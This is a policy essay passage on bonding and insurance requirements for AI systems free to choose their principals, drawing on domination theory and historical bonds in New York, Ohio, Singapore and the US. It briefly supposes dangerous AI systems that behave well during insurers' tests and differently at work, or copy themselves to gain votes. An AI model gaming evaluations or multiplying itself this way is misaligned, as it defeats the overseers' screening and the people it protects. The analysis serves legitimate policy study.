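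The remaining possibility is for the government to pay. Trout proposed this for AI in an earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). Developers would have to join a government scheme that covered catastrophes no private insurer would insure against, and would pay fees based on the risk they created. Experts, including the developers, would estimate that risk using a scoring method meant to reward honest answers.

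The fees matter because free public cover would subsidize dangerous activity. Critics say Price-Anderson does this, since reactor owners do not pay for the risk above its liability limit. Trout's scheme avoids the subsidy only if the estimates behind the fees are roughly right, and there is little experience of AI catastrophes to base them on.

### Damages for near misses

No court can collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the defendant or destroys the courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. He would let courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have been catastrophic.

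Suppose that releasing a system creates a probability *a* of a modest accident and a much smaller probability *b* of a catastrophe costing C, which nobody could pay. To make the developer bear the expected cost of the catastrophe, the punitive damages after a modest accident should be

bC / a

If each release has a 1 in 100 chance (*a*) of a modest accident and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance (*b*) of a catastrophe that does $10 billion of harm (C), the expected cost of the catastrophe is $10,000 per release. Because the developer would pay punitive damages only after a modest accident, which happens once in 100 releases, those damages must be $1 million to cover that expected cost. If the accident itself did $100,000 of harm, the developer would owe $1.1 million in total.

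Weil would also require developers to carry insurance so they could pay these awards. As Filan describes the proposal, a company would have to buy the insurance before creating an AI system capable of such harm. If no insurer would sell it, the company could not go ahead.

American law would restrict this use of punitive damages. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and in this example they are ten times as large. California and New York also generally forbid insurance against punitive damages. A bigger difficulty is that there may be no good evidence to show which probabilities are right. If a jury believed that *b* was 1 in 100,000, the punitive damages would be $10 million.

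An AI system that had chosen its own principal would usually be unable to pay an award of $1.1 million, so the developer would have to pay it, for risks the developer could have reduced before releasing the system. Even then, the method depends on smaller accidents happening first. Courts would have no near miss to punish if a system behaved well until it was capable of causing a catastrophe.

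## Who posts the bond, and the power it gives them

If an AI system may work only with cover, someone has to supply that cover. A developer or principal that could no longer forbid the system to leave might still keep it from leaving by refusing to back its next job. The dependence objection is that a bond requirement protects victims by making the AI system dependent on whoever can refuse or withdraw its cover.

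### Power that nobody uses

The objection applies even if bond posters behave well. Suppose an insurer has covered an AI system for years at a fair price and has never interfered with its choice of principals, but could cancel the policy at any time for any reason. Republican political theory, which takes its idea of freedom from ancient Rome, would count a person in that position as unfree, like a Roman slave whose kind master let him do much as he liked but could withdraw that permission whenever he chose.

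The philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of this idea. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he defines a person as dominated in a choice when someone else has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. One of his examples is an employer who could fire workers for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time, so that they can speak only because the employer permits it.

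Pettit also imagines a council that hires life-savers to watch a beach. If they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate everyone who came to the beach, however sensible their decisions. An insurer that decided which AI systems were fit to work would have a similar power. The problem in the example is that the life-savers' power has no limits, so it doesn't imply that beaches should have no life-savers.

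In Pettit's theory, domination is most serious when it affects basic liberties, which are the choices people need to live well in their society, such as making contracts and moving home. If an AI system had won the right to choose its principal, that choice would be an obvious candidate for a basic liberty. However, Pettit assumes that domination matters only when its victims are individual human beings, so anyone who uses his theory to argue that dependence wrongs an AI system has to extend it.

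An AI system's dependence on whoever posts its bond could matter to people even if it does not wrong the AI system. Salib and Goldstein's safety argument requires AI systems to gain from trade. In their model, each side gets 3 a round from honest trade and 1 without trade. A bond poster that charged the AI system 2 a round would take its entire gain from trade, so the system would have no such gain to lose by attacking.

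### Whether a right to leave is enough

Republican political theorists disagree about whether being able to leave any employer makes workers free. *Non-Domination, Workplace Republicanism, and the Justification of Worker Voice and Control* (Breen, 2017) describes two camps. Pettit and Frank Lovett think existing regulation, a free market and a right to leave, backed by an unconditional basic income, are enough. "Workplace republicans" disagree, and many want workers to have a say in how companies are run.

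In *Market Freedom as Antipower*, Taylor (2013) makes the strongest case that being able to leave frees workers from an employer's power. When a town has only one employer, as Butte, Montana, nearly did under the Anaconda Copper Mining Company, workers must put up with the employer's whims because they have nowhere else to go. In a perfectly competitive market, workers could leave a bad employer without losing anything by it, so no employer would have power over them. Managers would still give orders, but Taylor compares taking a job to letting a sushi chef choose your dinner, which is harmless if the chef keeps within understood limits and you can eat elsewhere.

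On this view, an insurer's conditions would be harmless if the AI system could easily switch to another insurer. But switching would usually cost money. A new insurer would know less about the system and might charge more, and the system might need tail cover for later claims about its earlier work.

Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, thinks that good alternatives to their current job are not enough to free workers from domination. He builds on Alex Gourevitch's argument that workers who can leave any particular employer must still work for some employer, because they do not own the tools, land or factories they would need to work for themselves. Bryan describes this domination as dependence on other people's cooperation or permission to do productive work. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that capitalists dominate even workers who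 could leave employment altogether and live on a basic income.

Bryan's description fits a bond requirement closely. An AI system with 20 insurers to choose from could ignore any one of them, but would still need one of the 20 to agree to cover it. Lawyers, doctors and engineers are already in a similar position. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, points out that they find it difficult or impossible to practise without liability insurance. Few people would say that insurers dominate surgeons, which suggests that needing permission is tolerable when several companies can give it and rules limit how they decide.

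A surgeon who loses her insurance can find other work, but an AI system that could do no work without cover could not pay for the computing power it runs on. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring a bond only for work that might harm strangers, so that a system without cover could still earn something.

### What each bond poster can do

The table shows how much power each possible bond poster would have if the law required cover and did nothing else.

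| Bond poster | Can it refuse or withdraw? | Who sets the price? | Can it attach conditions? | What it gains by using its power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Not against itself, though it needs enough money | Nobody, but the deposit earns less than it could elsewhere | No | Independence from other bond posters |
| Current principal | Yes | The principal, for example by paying lower fees | Yes | Keeps the system from leaving |
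| Developer | Yes | The developer, unless it has competitors | Yes | Income, and control over which rivals the system works for |
| Surety or insurer | Yes, though often only at renewal | The market, if there are several sellers | Yes | Fewer claims |
| Mutual fund of AI systems | Yes, by refusing or expelling members | The members | Yes | Lower contributions for existing members |
| The state | Yes, within its own laws | The government | Yes | Safety, fee income and political influence |

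An AI system that posts its own deposit needs nobody's permission, but few new systems could afford one. Suppose the system in the invented example gains $40,000 a year from choosing its principals freely, after running costs and precautions. If it saved all of this on top of its original $20,000, it would have the full $100,000 deposit in two years. A bond poster might therefore have power over a successful system only briefly, unless the price of cover took everything the system could have saved.

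The current principal is the worst party to post the bond for an AI system that wants to leave. It can refuse to cover the next job without giving a reason, and so keep a worker that a competitor might otherwise hire. Even an honest principal has reason to be cautious. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) imagines AI agents that own assets and trade with people as equals. He considers making an agent's "sponsor", the person who created or runs it, liable for everything it does, but warns that sponsors would then keep tight control to limit their liability.

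Xu has no data on this, but an example shows the incentive. Suppose an unusual job would earn an AI system an extra $10,000 and add $500 in expected harm. A sponsor that pays for the harm and gets none of the income expects to lose $500 by allowing the job, so it refuses. The system could offer the sponsor $1,000 to allow the job, but it would still need the sponsor's permission.

Xu recommends starting with sponsor liability and moving gradually to insurance and deposits. Sponsors would therefore control new systems most tightly, which makes sense while nobody knows how those systems behave. However, sponsors that benefited from this control would have reason to delay the change.

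### Buying cover from the developer

In his 2025 interview with Salib, Filan suggested that an AI system with legal rights might have to buy liability insurance from its developer. A developer such as Anthropic has the money that a new system lacks, and it would have a reason to make the system safe because it would pay the claims. The system could still bear part of each loss through a deductible.

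Salib had not considered the idea before, but he saw a problem with requiring the system to buy cover only from its developer. If the system needs cover to be free, it will pay an enormous amount, and the developer can charge far more than the cover costs to provide. Other companies could sell cover too, but then the developer would have less reason to make the system safe. Filan agreed that the price was a serious problem.

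In the invented example, fair cover costs $2,600 a year and free choice is worth $40,000. If the developer is the only seller, it can charge almost $40,000, which is nearly $37,400 more than the fair price. The system would then have the right to change principals but would gain almost nothing from using it, and it could not save for its own deposit. If other companies can also sell cover, competition will bring the price close to $2,600, and the system will keep most of the $37,400.

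A high price also keeps some systems from moving. Suppose the developer has made 1,000 AI systems, and free choice is worth $40,000 a year to half of them and $10,000 to the rest. If it must charge everyone the same, it can sell to all at $10,000 and make $7.4 million above the fair price, or sell to half at $40,000 and make $18.7 million. It will choose the higher price, and 500 systems will stay where they are.

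The developer would do better still if it could charge each system a different price. Taylor describes an employer that knows the lowest wage each worker would accept and pays only that, though he notes that employers rarely know this. A developer might know more about its AI systems, because it could offer cover to test copies at different prices and see when they refused. Charging each system the full value of its freedom would bring the developer $22.4 million above the fair price. All 1,000 systems could then move, but none would be better off.

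Competition solves the price problem, but Salib's other concern remains. In the earlier example, $5 million of extra training would halve the $20 million of harm that 10,000 copies cause each year. A developer that insured every copy would save $10 million a year in claims, so it would pay for the training. If it insured only a quarter of them, it would save $2.5 million a year and would not recover the cost if it replaced the model before the end of the second year.

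Lawmakers could make the developer share the cost of claims without letting it control who gets cover, for example by requiring it to reimburse any insurer for 60% of each claim. The training would then save the developer $6 million a year, more than the training costs, and the developer would have no say in where the systems worked. The cost of reimbursing insurers might still make developers reluctant to release any systems.

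### Insurers, mutual funds and the state

An independent insurer has less reason than a developer or principal to care which principal an AI system works for, as long as the risk is the same, but it still has reason to limit what the system may do. The payments news site PYMNTS expects insurers to base cover and premiums on permission controls, monitoring, audit trails and rules about when a human must approve an action. Most of these would not stop a system from changing principals, but a human who had to approve every large contract could veto the change. The insurer could prevent this by accepting approval from someone who did not work for the current principal.

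Insurers also refuse customers for reasons unrelated to how those customers behave. An insurer that already covers thousands of copies of one model may turn away another copy, however careful it is, to limit its losses if all the copies share a fault.

AI systems could insure each other instead. Xu describes organisations in which AI agents vote on how to spend a common fund, which could insure members against failures. Suppose 1,000 careful systems, each with a 2% chance a year of causing $100,000 of harm, set one up. They can expect about 20 claims a year. If each paid in $3,300, the fund could pay 33 claims, which would be enough in almost every year if the accidents were independent. A system with $20,000 could easily afford that contribution. But like an insurer, the fund could not pay everyone if its members all ran on the same model and failed together.

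A mutual fund has no outside owner to profit from high prices, but its existing members could still dominate newcomers. Xu suggests that votes might depend on how much computing power, reputation or digital currency each member has. The members with the most votes could then keep out new systems that would compete with them for work. Giving every member one vote would not necessarily help, since a system might copy itself to get more votes.

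The state could provide cover without seeking a profit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that if the government promised to pay for the largest losses, private cover would be less likely to disappear suddenly. In return, the government could demand better security, more transparency or a share of premiums. A government could abuse this power, for instance by refusing cover to an AI system that worked for its political opponents. An AI system that loses an insurer can try another, but it may have no other government to ask. Pettit notes that republican thinkers have usually worried more about domination by the state than by private individuals.

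### Remedies

Competition would protect AI systems best if insurers made their decisions separately. Taylor notes that hospitals in the same area sometimes agree on what to pay nurses, under the name "wage standardization". Insurers could likewise agree to refuse certain AI systems. A ban on shared blacklists would help, but insurers would still need to share claims records, because otherwise a system could escape a bad record by changing insurers. The law could let insurers share those records but not their decisions about which systems to refuse.

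Pettit's reply to a critic, Niko Kolodny, helps explain what is wrong with a blacklist. Kolodny argues that, on Pettit's theory, any group that could join forces against someone already dominates that person, so nobody can escape domination. Pettit answers that a group has this power only if its members know they can act together. Hostile customers in a café dominate a stranger if each knows that the others would support an attempt to drive the stranger out. By this test, 20 insurers dominate an AI system as a group if they honour each other's refusals, but not if they decide separately.

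If 20 insurers all bought risk scores from the same company, a low score could shut a system out without any agreement among the insurers. Adding more insurers would not solve this, so the system would need a right to challenge the score itself.

Where only one company sells cover, a regulator could limit the price. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) suggests regulated premiums or a mutual insurer to stop a single insurer from abusing its position. A developer that wanted to keep the system could still refuse to sell cover at the regulated price, so the regulator would also need to require it to sell.

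An AI system that owned its insurance policy could leave its principal without asking for anything, so the principal could not use the cover to keep the system. American health insurance shows the problem with leaving cover to employers. In 1994 the economist Brigitte Madrian estimated that health insurance from an employer reduced the share of workers who chose to leave their jobs from 16% to 12% a year, though some other studies found little effect. The principal could still pay the premium on the system's policy as part of the system's fee. Owning a policy is not an option for a system that no insurer will accept.

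For AI systems that insurers reject, the law could copy how American states get coverage for drivers in the same position. Some states assign these drivers to insurers in proportion to each company's market share. Premiums have to be affordable but high enough to encourage care.

Suppose insurers reject 500 of 10,000 AI systems because they take no precautions. Covering each one costs $13,000 a year, but the law limits the price to $5,200. Spreading the $3.9 million shortfall across the other 9,500 systems adds about $410 to each premium. A rejected system could take the precautions and buy ordinary cover for a total of about $6,010, but it is cheaper to take none and pay $5,200. If the limit were $8,000, the others would pay only about $260 extra, and a rejected system would save more than $2,000 a year by taking the precautions.

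A notice period would protect a system that lost its insurer mid-job. Giving a careless system 90 days to find new cover would expose the insurer to about $2,500 in expected claims, compared with about $500 for a careful one. The delay could be disastrous if the insurer had found signs that the system was planning something much worse than a $100,000 mistake. The law could allow immediate suspension in such cases, followed by a quick hearing. An insurer that had to compensate the system for a groundless suspension would have reason to use this power carefully.

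Rules could also require insurers to give reasons for refusing an AI system and to let it appeal. Taylor discusses a similar proposal by Nien-hê Hsieh, who wants workers to be able to contest decisions inside their companies because leaving is not always possible. Taylor prefers competition and fears that giving one side more power may replace one kind of domination with another. But he accepts that workers may need a say where competition is hard to establish. AI systems would need a say at first, since insurers do not yet sell policies to them.

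An appeal would be most useful if the remedy depended on the reason for refusal. A system that had failed a safety test could try to show that the test was wrong or that the system had since changed. If the insurer already covered too many copies of the same model, the system could get cover through the shared arrangement for rejected customers, since it had done nothing to justify exclusion.

Public bonds would go further. The government could guarantee a bond to every AI system that met published conditions, and a court could order officials to issue one if they refused without good reason. The fee would have to depend on risk, for the same reason as with the petrol tanks. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes returning the fees from a government scheme to the AI industry to pay for research on reducing the risks. That would also give the government less reason to overcharge.

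### Screening out dangerous systems

Any rule that makes bonding or insurance easier to get may also help a dangerous AI system get it. Bond posters can keep such a system from taking work only if they can refuse to back it, but that power also makes safe systems depend on them.

Some writers think this kind of private control is a good reason to require insurance. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers have advantages over governments in collecting and using the information needed to set safety standards, and could give people better incentives. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* expects insurers of catastrophic AI risks to monitor developers, pay for safety research and press for stricter laws, and suggests they might do this better than public institutions now can. On this view, an AI system should not be working if no one will back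 it.

Insurers already influence the police in this way. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016) explains that American towns and cities buy insurance against claims over their officers' conduct, often including deliberate acts such as assault. Insurers try to reduce those claims through "loss prevention" and so act as private regulators. They can also withdraw coverage. Maywood, a small city in California, closed its police department in 2010 after losing its insurance, largely because of claims against its officers, and the county sheriff took over.

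Residents of Maywood may have been better off without that police department, but the example shows how much power an insurer has over a customer that cannot operate without cover. Maywood had a long record of claims to justify the decision. A new AI system may have no record at all, so an insurer may refuse to cover it because information is lacking rather than because there is evidence of danger.

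Suppose 1,000 AI systems apply for cover and 50 of them are dangerous. A test identifies 80% of the dangerous ones but also fails 10% of the safe ones. Insurers that rely on it will refuse 40 dangerous systems and 95 safe ones, so most of those refused will be safe. If the law made insurers accept every applicant, all 50 dangerous systems could work.

An appeal might let 60 of the 95 safe systems back in, along with 5 of the 40 dangerous ones. If free choice is worth $37,400 a year to each safe system after it pays for cover, the 60 would gain about $2.2 million a year in total. The appeal would be worth having if the expected harm from each of the five dangerous systems was less than about $450,000 a year. Letting dangerous systems back in may be a reasonable risk if they keep accounts, but not if one could disable a power grid. The calculation also gives an AI system's gains the same weight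 as people's losses, which many people would reject.

On Pettit's theory, a power to refuse need not be domination, because domination requires a power to interfere more or less at will. Life-savers who could close a beach only when the sea was dangerous, and had to justify their decision, would have much less power over swimmers than if they could close it at will. An insurer that could refuse an AI system only on evidence of danger would be similarly limited, and could still screen out many dangerous systems.

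However, publishing the evidence could make the screening worse. An AI system that knew how an insurer tested for danger might behave well during the test and differently at work. But the system could not show that a secret test was unfair. An independent reviewer could examine the test in private and question the insurer, though the system would have to trust the reviewer.

Lawmakers could also separate permission to work from insurance. A public body would decide which AI systems were too dangerous to work, and would have to give reasons and allow appeals. Insurers would have to offer cover to every system it approved, but could charge more for those that seemed riskier. This would give up some of the advantage that Ben-Shahar and Logue see in private regulation, because an insurer could not keep an approved system from working, even if it had serious doubts about it.

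## When people needed a bond to work or live free

Colonial New York required a bond before an enslaved person could be freed, early Ohio required one before a free Black person could settle there, and modern Singapore requires one before a migrant worker can take a job. The United States, by contrast, has a program that supplies bonds for people whom employers might otherwise turn away, such as former prisoners. These cases are evidence about bonding as an institution, and comparing them does not imply that AI systems are morally like any of these groups.

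### Two hundred pounds to free a slave

Until 1712 an owner in New York could free a slave without involving the colony's government. Most towns required approval from the local overseers of the poor, and some asked for a bond in case the freed person later needed public support. McManus (2001), in *A History of Negro Slavery in New York*, explains that towns wanted to stop owners from abandoning old or sick slaves under the pretext of freeing them.

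In April 1712 about two dozen enslaved people in New York City set fire to an outhouse and attacked the white colonists who came to put it out, killing nine. The authorities executed as many as 21 people. In December the colony's assembly passed an act requiring any owner who freed a slave to post a £200 bond guaranteeing the freed person £20 a year for life. *In the Shadow of Slavery* (Harris 2021) puts £200 at four to five times the price of an adult enslaved man. People freed under the act could not own a house or land in the colony.

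The assembly's stated reason was poverty. The act described freed people as idle and often a financial burden on the places where they lived, according to *Chapter Ten* (2007), part of a study of slavery in New York. McManus and Harris both think the real purpose was to discourage manumission. The ban on owning land supports their view, since it made freed people more likely to need poor relief. Robert Hunter, the governor, expected officials in London to find the act too severe, and told them in his *Letter on the 1712 Slave Revolt* that "nothing less could please the people".

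The act also let an executor void a grant of freedom in a will by refusing to give the required security. In 1715 a butcher named George Norton left a will that freed a man called Sam and gave him £30 and another enslaved man, Robin, to help him carry on the trade. Norton's executor, Ebenezer Wilson, refused to give the security, and Sam lost both his freedom and his legacy. In 1717 Sam complained to a court that Wilson had kept the money and Robin but still made Sam clothe Robin and support him when he was sick.

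Hunter had already reported the case to London in a letter of November 1715, which British History Online summarises. He pointed out that the act set no penalty for an executor who refused and gave nobody a way to compel one. He also warned that slaves with no hope of freedom would work carelessly and might rebel again. Norton had wanted to free Sam as a reward for good service, but Sam could not be freed without Wilson's signature. Any bond requirement can have this effect if the person who must sign can refuse without a reason.

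The assembly dropped the £20 annuity in 1717, partly because slaves with no hope of freedom had less reason to serve well. It kept the £200 bond, which now guaranteed only that the former owner would support the freed person if he or she became a public charge. Harris calls the security a deposit, but surviving records suggest a promise to pay later. In 1769, for example, two executors bound themselves for £200 to protect the government against the cost of supporting a freed man called Cambridge. An owner who expected a former slave to stay healthy and employed therefore risked much less after 1717. The bond also shrank relative to the price of a slave. Harris reports that a healthy man sold for £100 by 1760, half the value of the bond.

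The number of people the bond kept in slavery is hard to estimate. McManus writes that it "virtually ended private emancipation". That seems right for the first five years, since *Chapter Ten* found only one owner, Norton, who tried to free a slave by will. The effect over the longer period is less clear. In a sample of wills and deeds from the six southern counties, owners freed 22 people in the 43 years before the act and 237 in the next 73 years, so the yearly average rose from about 0.5 to 3.2.

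The bond may still have prevented some manumissions despite that increase. The enslaved population of those counties more than doubled between 1698 and 1723 and kept growing, and fewer records survive from the early years, both of which could have contributed to the increase. Manumission had been rare when no bond was required, because owners did not want to give up valuable property, and it stayed rare afterwards. Historians cannot separate the bond's effect from that reluctance without knowing how many owners considered freeing someone and gave up because of the bond.

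In 1785, the state of New York replaced the bond for most slaves with a certificate (McManus dates the change to 1788). An owner could now free someone between the ages of 21 and 50 if the overseers of the poor certified that the person could support themselves. The overseers met the person first, and their questions could be as simple as how he felt. Once they had signed, the town had to pay for any support the person later needed. An owner who freed someone without a certificate remained liable. Isaac Denniston did so in 1820 with a man called Christian, and when Christian's health failed, a court made Denniston responsible for his support.

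Manumission then became common. In the sample, owners freed 1,876 people by deed between 1701 and 1831, only 31 of them before the change. *Transition to Freedom* (2007), from the same study, estimates that owners freed more than 85% of the slaves in the six counties between 1785 and 1827. The certificate made it easier for willing owners to free slaves, but it probably wasn't what made most of them willing. The American Revolution and years of Quaker campaigning had changed opinion about slavery. Some Quakers had already freed slaves in the 1770s without following the bond rules. The legislature validated those manumissions in 1798 and began a gradual emancipation in 1799.

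After 1785, opponents of slavery used bonds for the opposite purpose. Some owners promised to free a slave after a fixed number of years, but the slave had little protection if the owner broke the promise or sold him. The New York Manumission Society, which Quakers helped to found, arranged for such owners to post bonds of their own, so that the more powerful party would lose money if he didn't free the other. Edmund Griswold, for instance, gave a $200 bond that he would free a man called Frank in five years.

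### Five hundred dollars to settle in Ohio

Ohio banned slavery, but its legislature did not want Black people to settle there. An 1804 statute, reproduced in part in House Divided's *An act to regulate black and mulatto persons*, required Black settlers to show a court certificate proving they were free. Equal Justice Initiative's *Ohio's "Black Laws"* adds that Black residents had to register with the county clerk and pay a fee of 12½ cents.

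The legislature went much further in 1807, when it gave a Black person who moved to Ohio 20 days to give a $500 bond with at least two property owners as sureties. *Black Laws* describes the bond as security against the settler's becoming a public charge, while Milestone Documents' *Ohio Black Code* says the property owners had to vouch for the settler's good behaviour. The statute covered both. Local officials could remove people who did not comply, and anyone who employed them risked a fine of up to $100.

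As in New York after 1717, nobody had to pay the money upfront. But $500 was more than a labourer earned in a year, and the settler had to find two people willing to risk it. Someone who had just arrived would seldom know two property owners that well. A settler who found them would have had good reason not to offend them, even if they asked for nothing in return.

The 1807 law also barred Black people from testifying in any case with a white party. If officials sued a white surety for payment, claiming that the bonded settler had misbehaved, the settler could not have testified about what had happened.

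The law did not keep Black settlers out of Ohio. According to EBSCO, the state's Black population grew from 500 in 1800 to nearly 2,000 in 1810, though most of that growth probably came before the first restrictions. The 1850 census counted more than 25,000, shortly after the legislature had repealed most of the restrictions. Settlers kept coming partly because officials in most places did not demand the bond. The Encyclopedia of Cleveland History describes growing opposition to slavery in the north-east of the state, where the laws had less support.

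Lax enforcement made the bond easier to live with but left thousands of people in breach of the law, and officials could enforce it against them at any time. Cincinnati's Black population had grown quickly in the 1820s to more than 2,000, and some white workers resented the competition for jobs. At the end of June 1829, township officials there announced that they would enforce the 1807 law and gave Black residents 30 days to post bonds or leave.

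Black leaders asked for more time and sent two men to Upper Canada, now Ontario, to look for land. In August, before most people had moved, white mobs attacked Black neighbourhoods and destroyed homes and shops. Historians estimate that about 1,100 to 1,500 people left the city, perhaps half the Black population. Some founded a settlement in Canada and called it Wilberforce.

The violence makes it hard to separate out the bond's effect. Many of those who left in the autumn were escaping the mobs, but the search for land began before the attacks, so the threat of enforcement had already persuaded some people to go. The historian Nikki Taylor also argues against treating the departure simply as an expulsion, because Black residents organised it themselves and some saw Canada as a chance for a freer life. Whatever legislators intended by the bond requirement in 1807, officials in 1829 could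 use it as a legal ground for removing people.

### Singapore's bond for domestic workers

A household in Singapore that hires a migrant domestic worker must buy a S$5,000 security bond from a bank or insurer before she arrives, unless she is Malaysian. The Ministry of Manpower's *Security bond requirements for MDWs* describes it as a pledge to pay the government if the employer or the worker breaks the conditions of her work permit. The employer may not charge the worker for the bond.

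The worker therefore needs no savings and no surety. But the employer stands to lose money over things she does. FWD's *What is the security bond*, an insurer's guide, lists four grounds on which the ministry may claim the money:

- The employer or the worker violates a condition of the permit or the bond.
- The employer pays her late.
- The employer does not send her home when the permit ends.
- She goes missing.

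The rule on late pay should protect the worker, but the money goes to the government, and she would have to recover her wages separately. Sassy Mama, a lifestyle site for parents, says the bond's main aim is to make sure she leaves the country when her permit ends. The site is not an official source, but the rules fit its description, since the employer's liability ends only after she has gone home or another employer has taken her on.

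Human Rights Watch reported in 2005 that some employers in Singapore kept domestic workers indoors, refused them days off or forbade them to meet people, and that the bond gave employers a reason to do so. At the time, an employer could lose the full S$5,000 bond if the worker ran away or became pregnant, which her permit forbade, and confining her made both less likely.

The government softened the rules in 2010. An employer is no longer liable when a worker breaks conditions that are her own responsibility, such as the one on pregnancy, if the employer told her about them and reported the breach. If she goes missing, the employer loses only half the bond, provided it made a reasonable effort to find her and filed a police report. In *Doesn't MOM have a security bond requirement*, the ministry says it takes the money only when the employer has failed in its own obligations, and only after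 investigating and hearing from the employer.

Employers can also pay an extra premium to cut their liability from S$5,000 to S$250, according to MoneySmart's *Maid Security Bond Singapore*. The insurer that issues the bond then gives up its right to recover more than S$250 from the employer, so the bond works much more like insurance.

These changes mean the bond gives employers much less reason to lock a worker in the flat. For an employer who sees a 1 in 50 chance that the worker will go missing, the expected loss was S$100 under the old rules. It is S$50 if the employer loses only half the bond, and S$5 with the insurer's waiver.

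Even S$100 is not much of a reason to confine a worker, which suggests that employers either exaggerated the risk or had other motives. Many had paid a worker's recruitment fees in advance and planned to recover the money from her wages, so they would lose that too if she left. Some wanted her to work every day. The Human Rights Watch report relied heavily on interviews, which are good evidence that employers confined workers but cannot show how many would have stopped without the bond. Comparing the years before and after 2010 would not settle the matter, because Singapore later introduced a weekly rest day as well. A comparison with Malaysian workers, who need no bond, would help only if their jobs and employers were similar.

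When a worker changes employers, her old employer is released from the bond and the new one must buy another, even if the two employers are relatives living at the same address, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Why do I need to get a new security bond*. This is a small obstacle by itself, because a bond is cheap and easy to find. The larger obstacle is that she generally needs her current employer's consent to transfer. If the government abolished the bond but kept that rule, she would still depend on her employer.

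### Bonds that the American government supplies

Commercial fidelity bonds usually exclude workers with a known history of dishonesty, so since 1966 the US Department of Labor's Federal Bonding Program has offered free bonds to businesses that hire former prisoners. It also serves other applicants whom employers see as risky, including people recovering from addiction, people with poor credit and welfare recipients.

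The usual bond is for $5,000, though an employer can ask for up to $25,000. It lasts six months and has no deductible. After that, if the worker has been honest, the employer can buy commercial cover from the bonding company. The worker pays nothing and signs no promise to repay claims, so the worker needs no collateral or co-signer.

The program reports that it has issued more than 50,000 bonds, about 1% of which have led to a claim. The expected cost of claims on a $5,000 bond is therefore at most about $50. This suggests that insurers who refuse all former prisoners turn away many people they could safely cover.

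The claim rate is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Employers probably hired the applicants they trusted most. Six months is a short time, and employers may not notice or report small thefts. The claim rate also doesn't show how often similar workers without a bond stole, or whether other new employees were any more honest. Nor does it show whether the program achieved its main purpose of getting people hired, because some employers may have accepted the free bond after they had already decided to hire someone.

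The economists Zoë Cullen, Will Dobbie and Mitchell Hoffman studied hiring more directly. Working with a company that supplies temporary staff, they asked managers at nearly a thousand American businesses whether they would accept workers with a criminal record. The managers' answers could affect which workers they were later sent. Without any inducement, 39% of businesses were willing. When the researchers offered insurance against theft and safety incidents, more than half were. The researchers assigned the offers at random, so the insurance probably caused the increase. But the jobs were temporary, and the insurance was not the federal bond.

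The federal program would be of little use to an AI system that chose its own principals, even if the law made it eligible. The program covers employees but not the self-employed, and its bonds, like other fidelity bonds, repay only the employer.

### Comparing the four

The table compares the bonds, using New York's rules after 1717.

| Bond | Who posted it | Who could lose money | Did it move with the person? | Who received the money |
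|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Former owner or executor | The owner or the estate | Yes, it did not depend on an employer | Local authorities responsible for the poor |
| Ohio | The settler, with two sureties | The settler and the sureties | Yes, within the state | Local authorities responsible for the poor |
| Singapore | The employer | The employer, or its insurer | No | The government |
| Federal Bonding Program | The government | The bonding company | No, but a new employer can ask for another | The employer |

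A portable bond does not by itself make a worker free. The New York and Ohio bonds did not tie anyone to an employer, but they helped determine who could leave slavery or settle in the state. Singapore's bond keeps few people out, because employers want the workers and can easily buy the cover, but it gives each employer a financial interest in what the worker does outside working hours. A law could make cover for AI systems portable so that they depend less on one principal, but many systems might still be unable to get cover.

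The federal program appears to have helped the people it covers, and its bonds come from a government that neither employs them nor profits by refusing them. That is some reason for the state to supply the bonds, but this program, unlike the other three, is voluntary. A former prisoner it turns down may still take any job an employer offers. A state that issued compulsory bonds would have far more power over applicants than the Department of Labor has.

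The legislators in New York and Ohio also meant to limit the number of free Black people, and they combined the bonds with bans on owning land or giving evidence. Much of the harm came from those bans and the racism behind them. American building contractors and notaries also need bonds, but they don't face expulsion. These four cases involve people with little power, so they show how a bond requirement can go wrong but are weaker evidence of how often it does.

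These cases provide almost no evidence on whether a bond compensates strangers or makes anyone more careful. The New York bond protected taxpayers from having to support someone who fell into poverty, and Singapore's mainly insures the government against a worker who stays in the country illegally. Ohio's condition of good behaviour came closest to covering harm to other people, but any money was to go to the authorities. The studies of oil wells and fuel tanks are better evidence about preventing damage.

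Poverty and disappearance are also easier to recognise than most of the harm an AI system might do. An overseer of the poor knew when someone had asked for support, and an immigration ministry knows whether a worker has left the country. With an AI system, someone might have to work out months later which of several employers a mistake belonged to.
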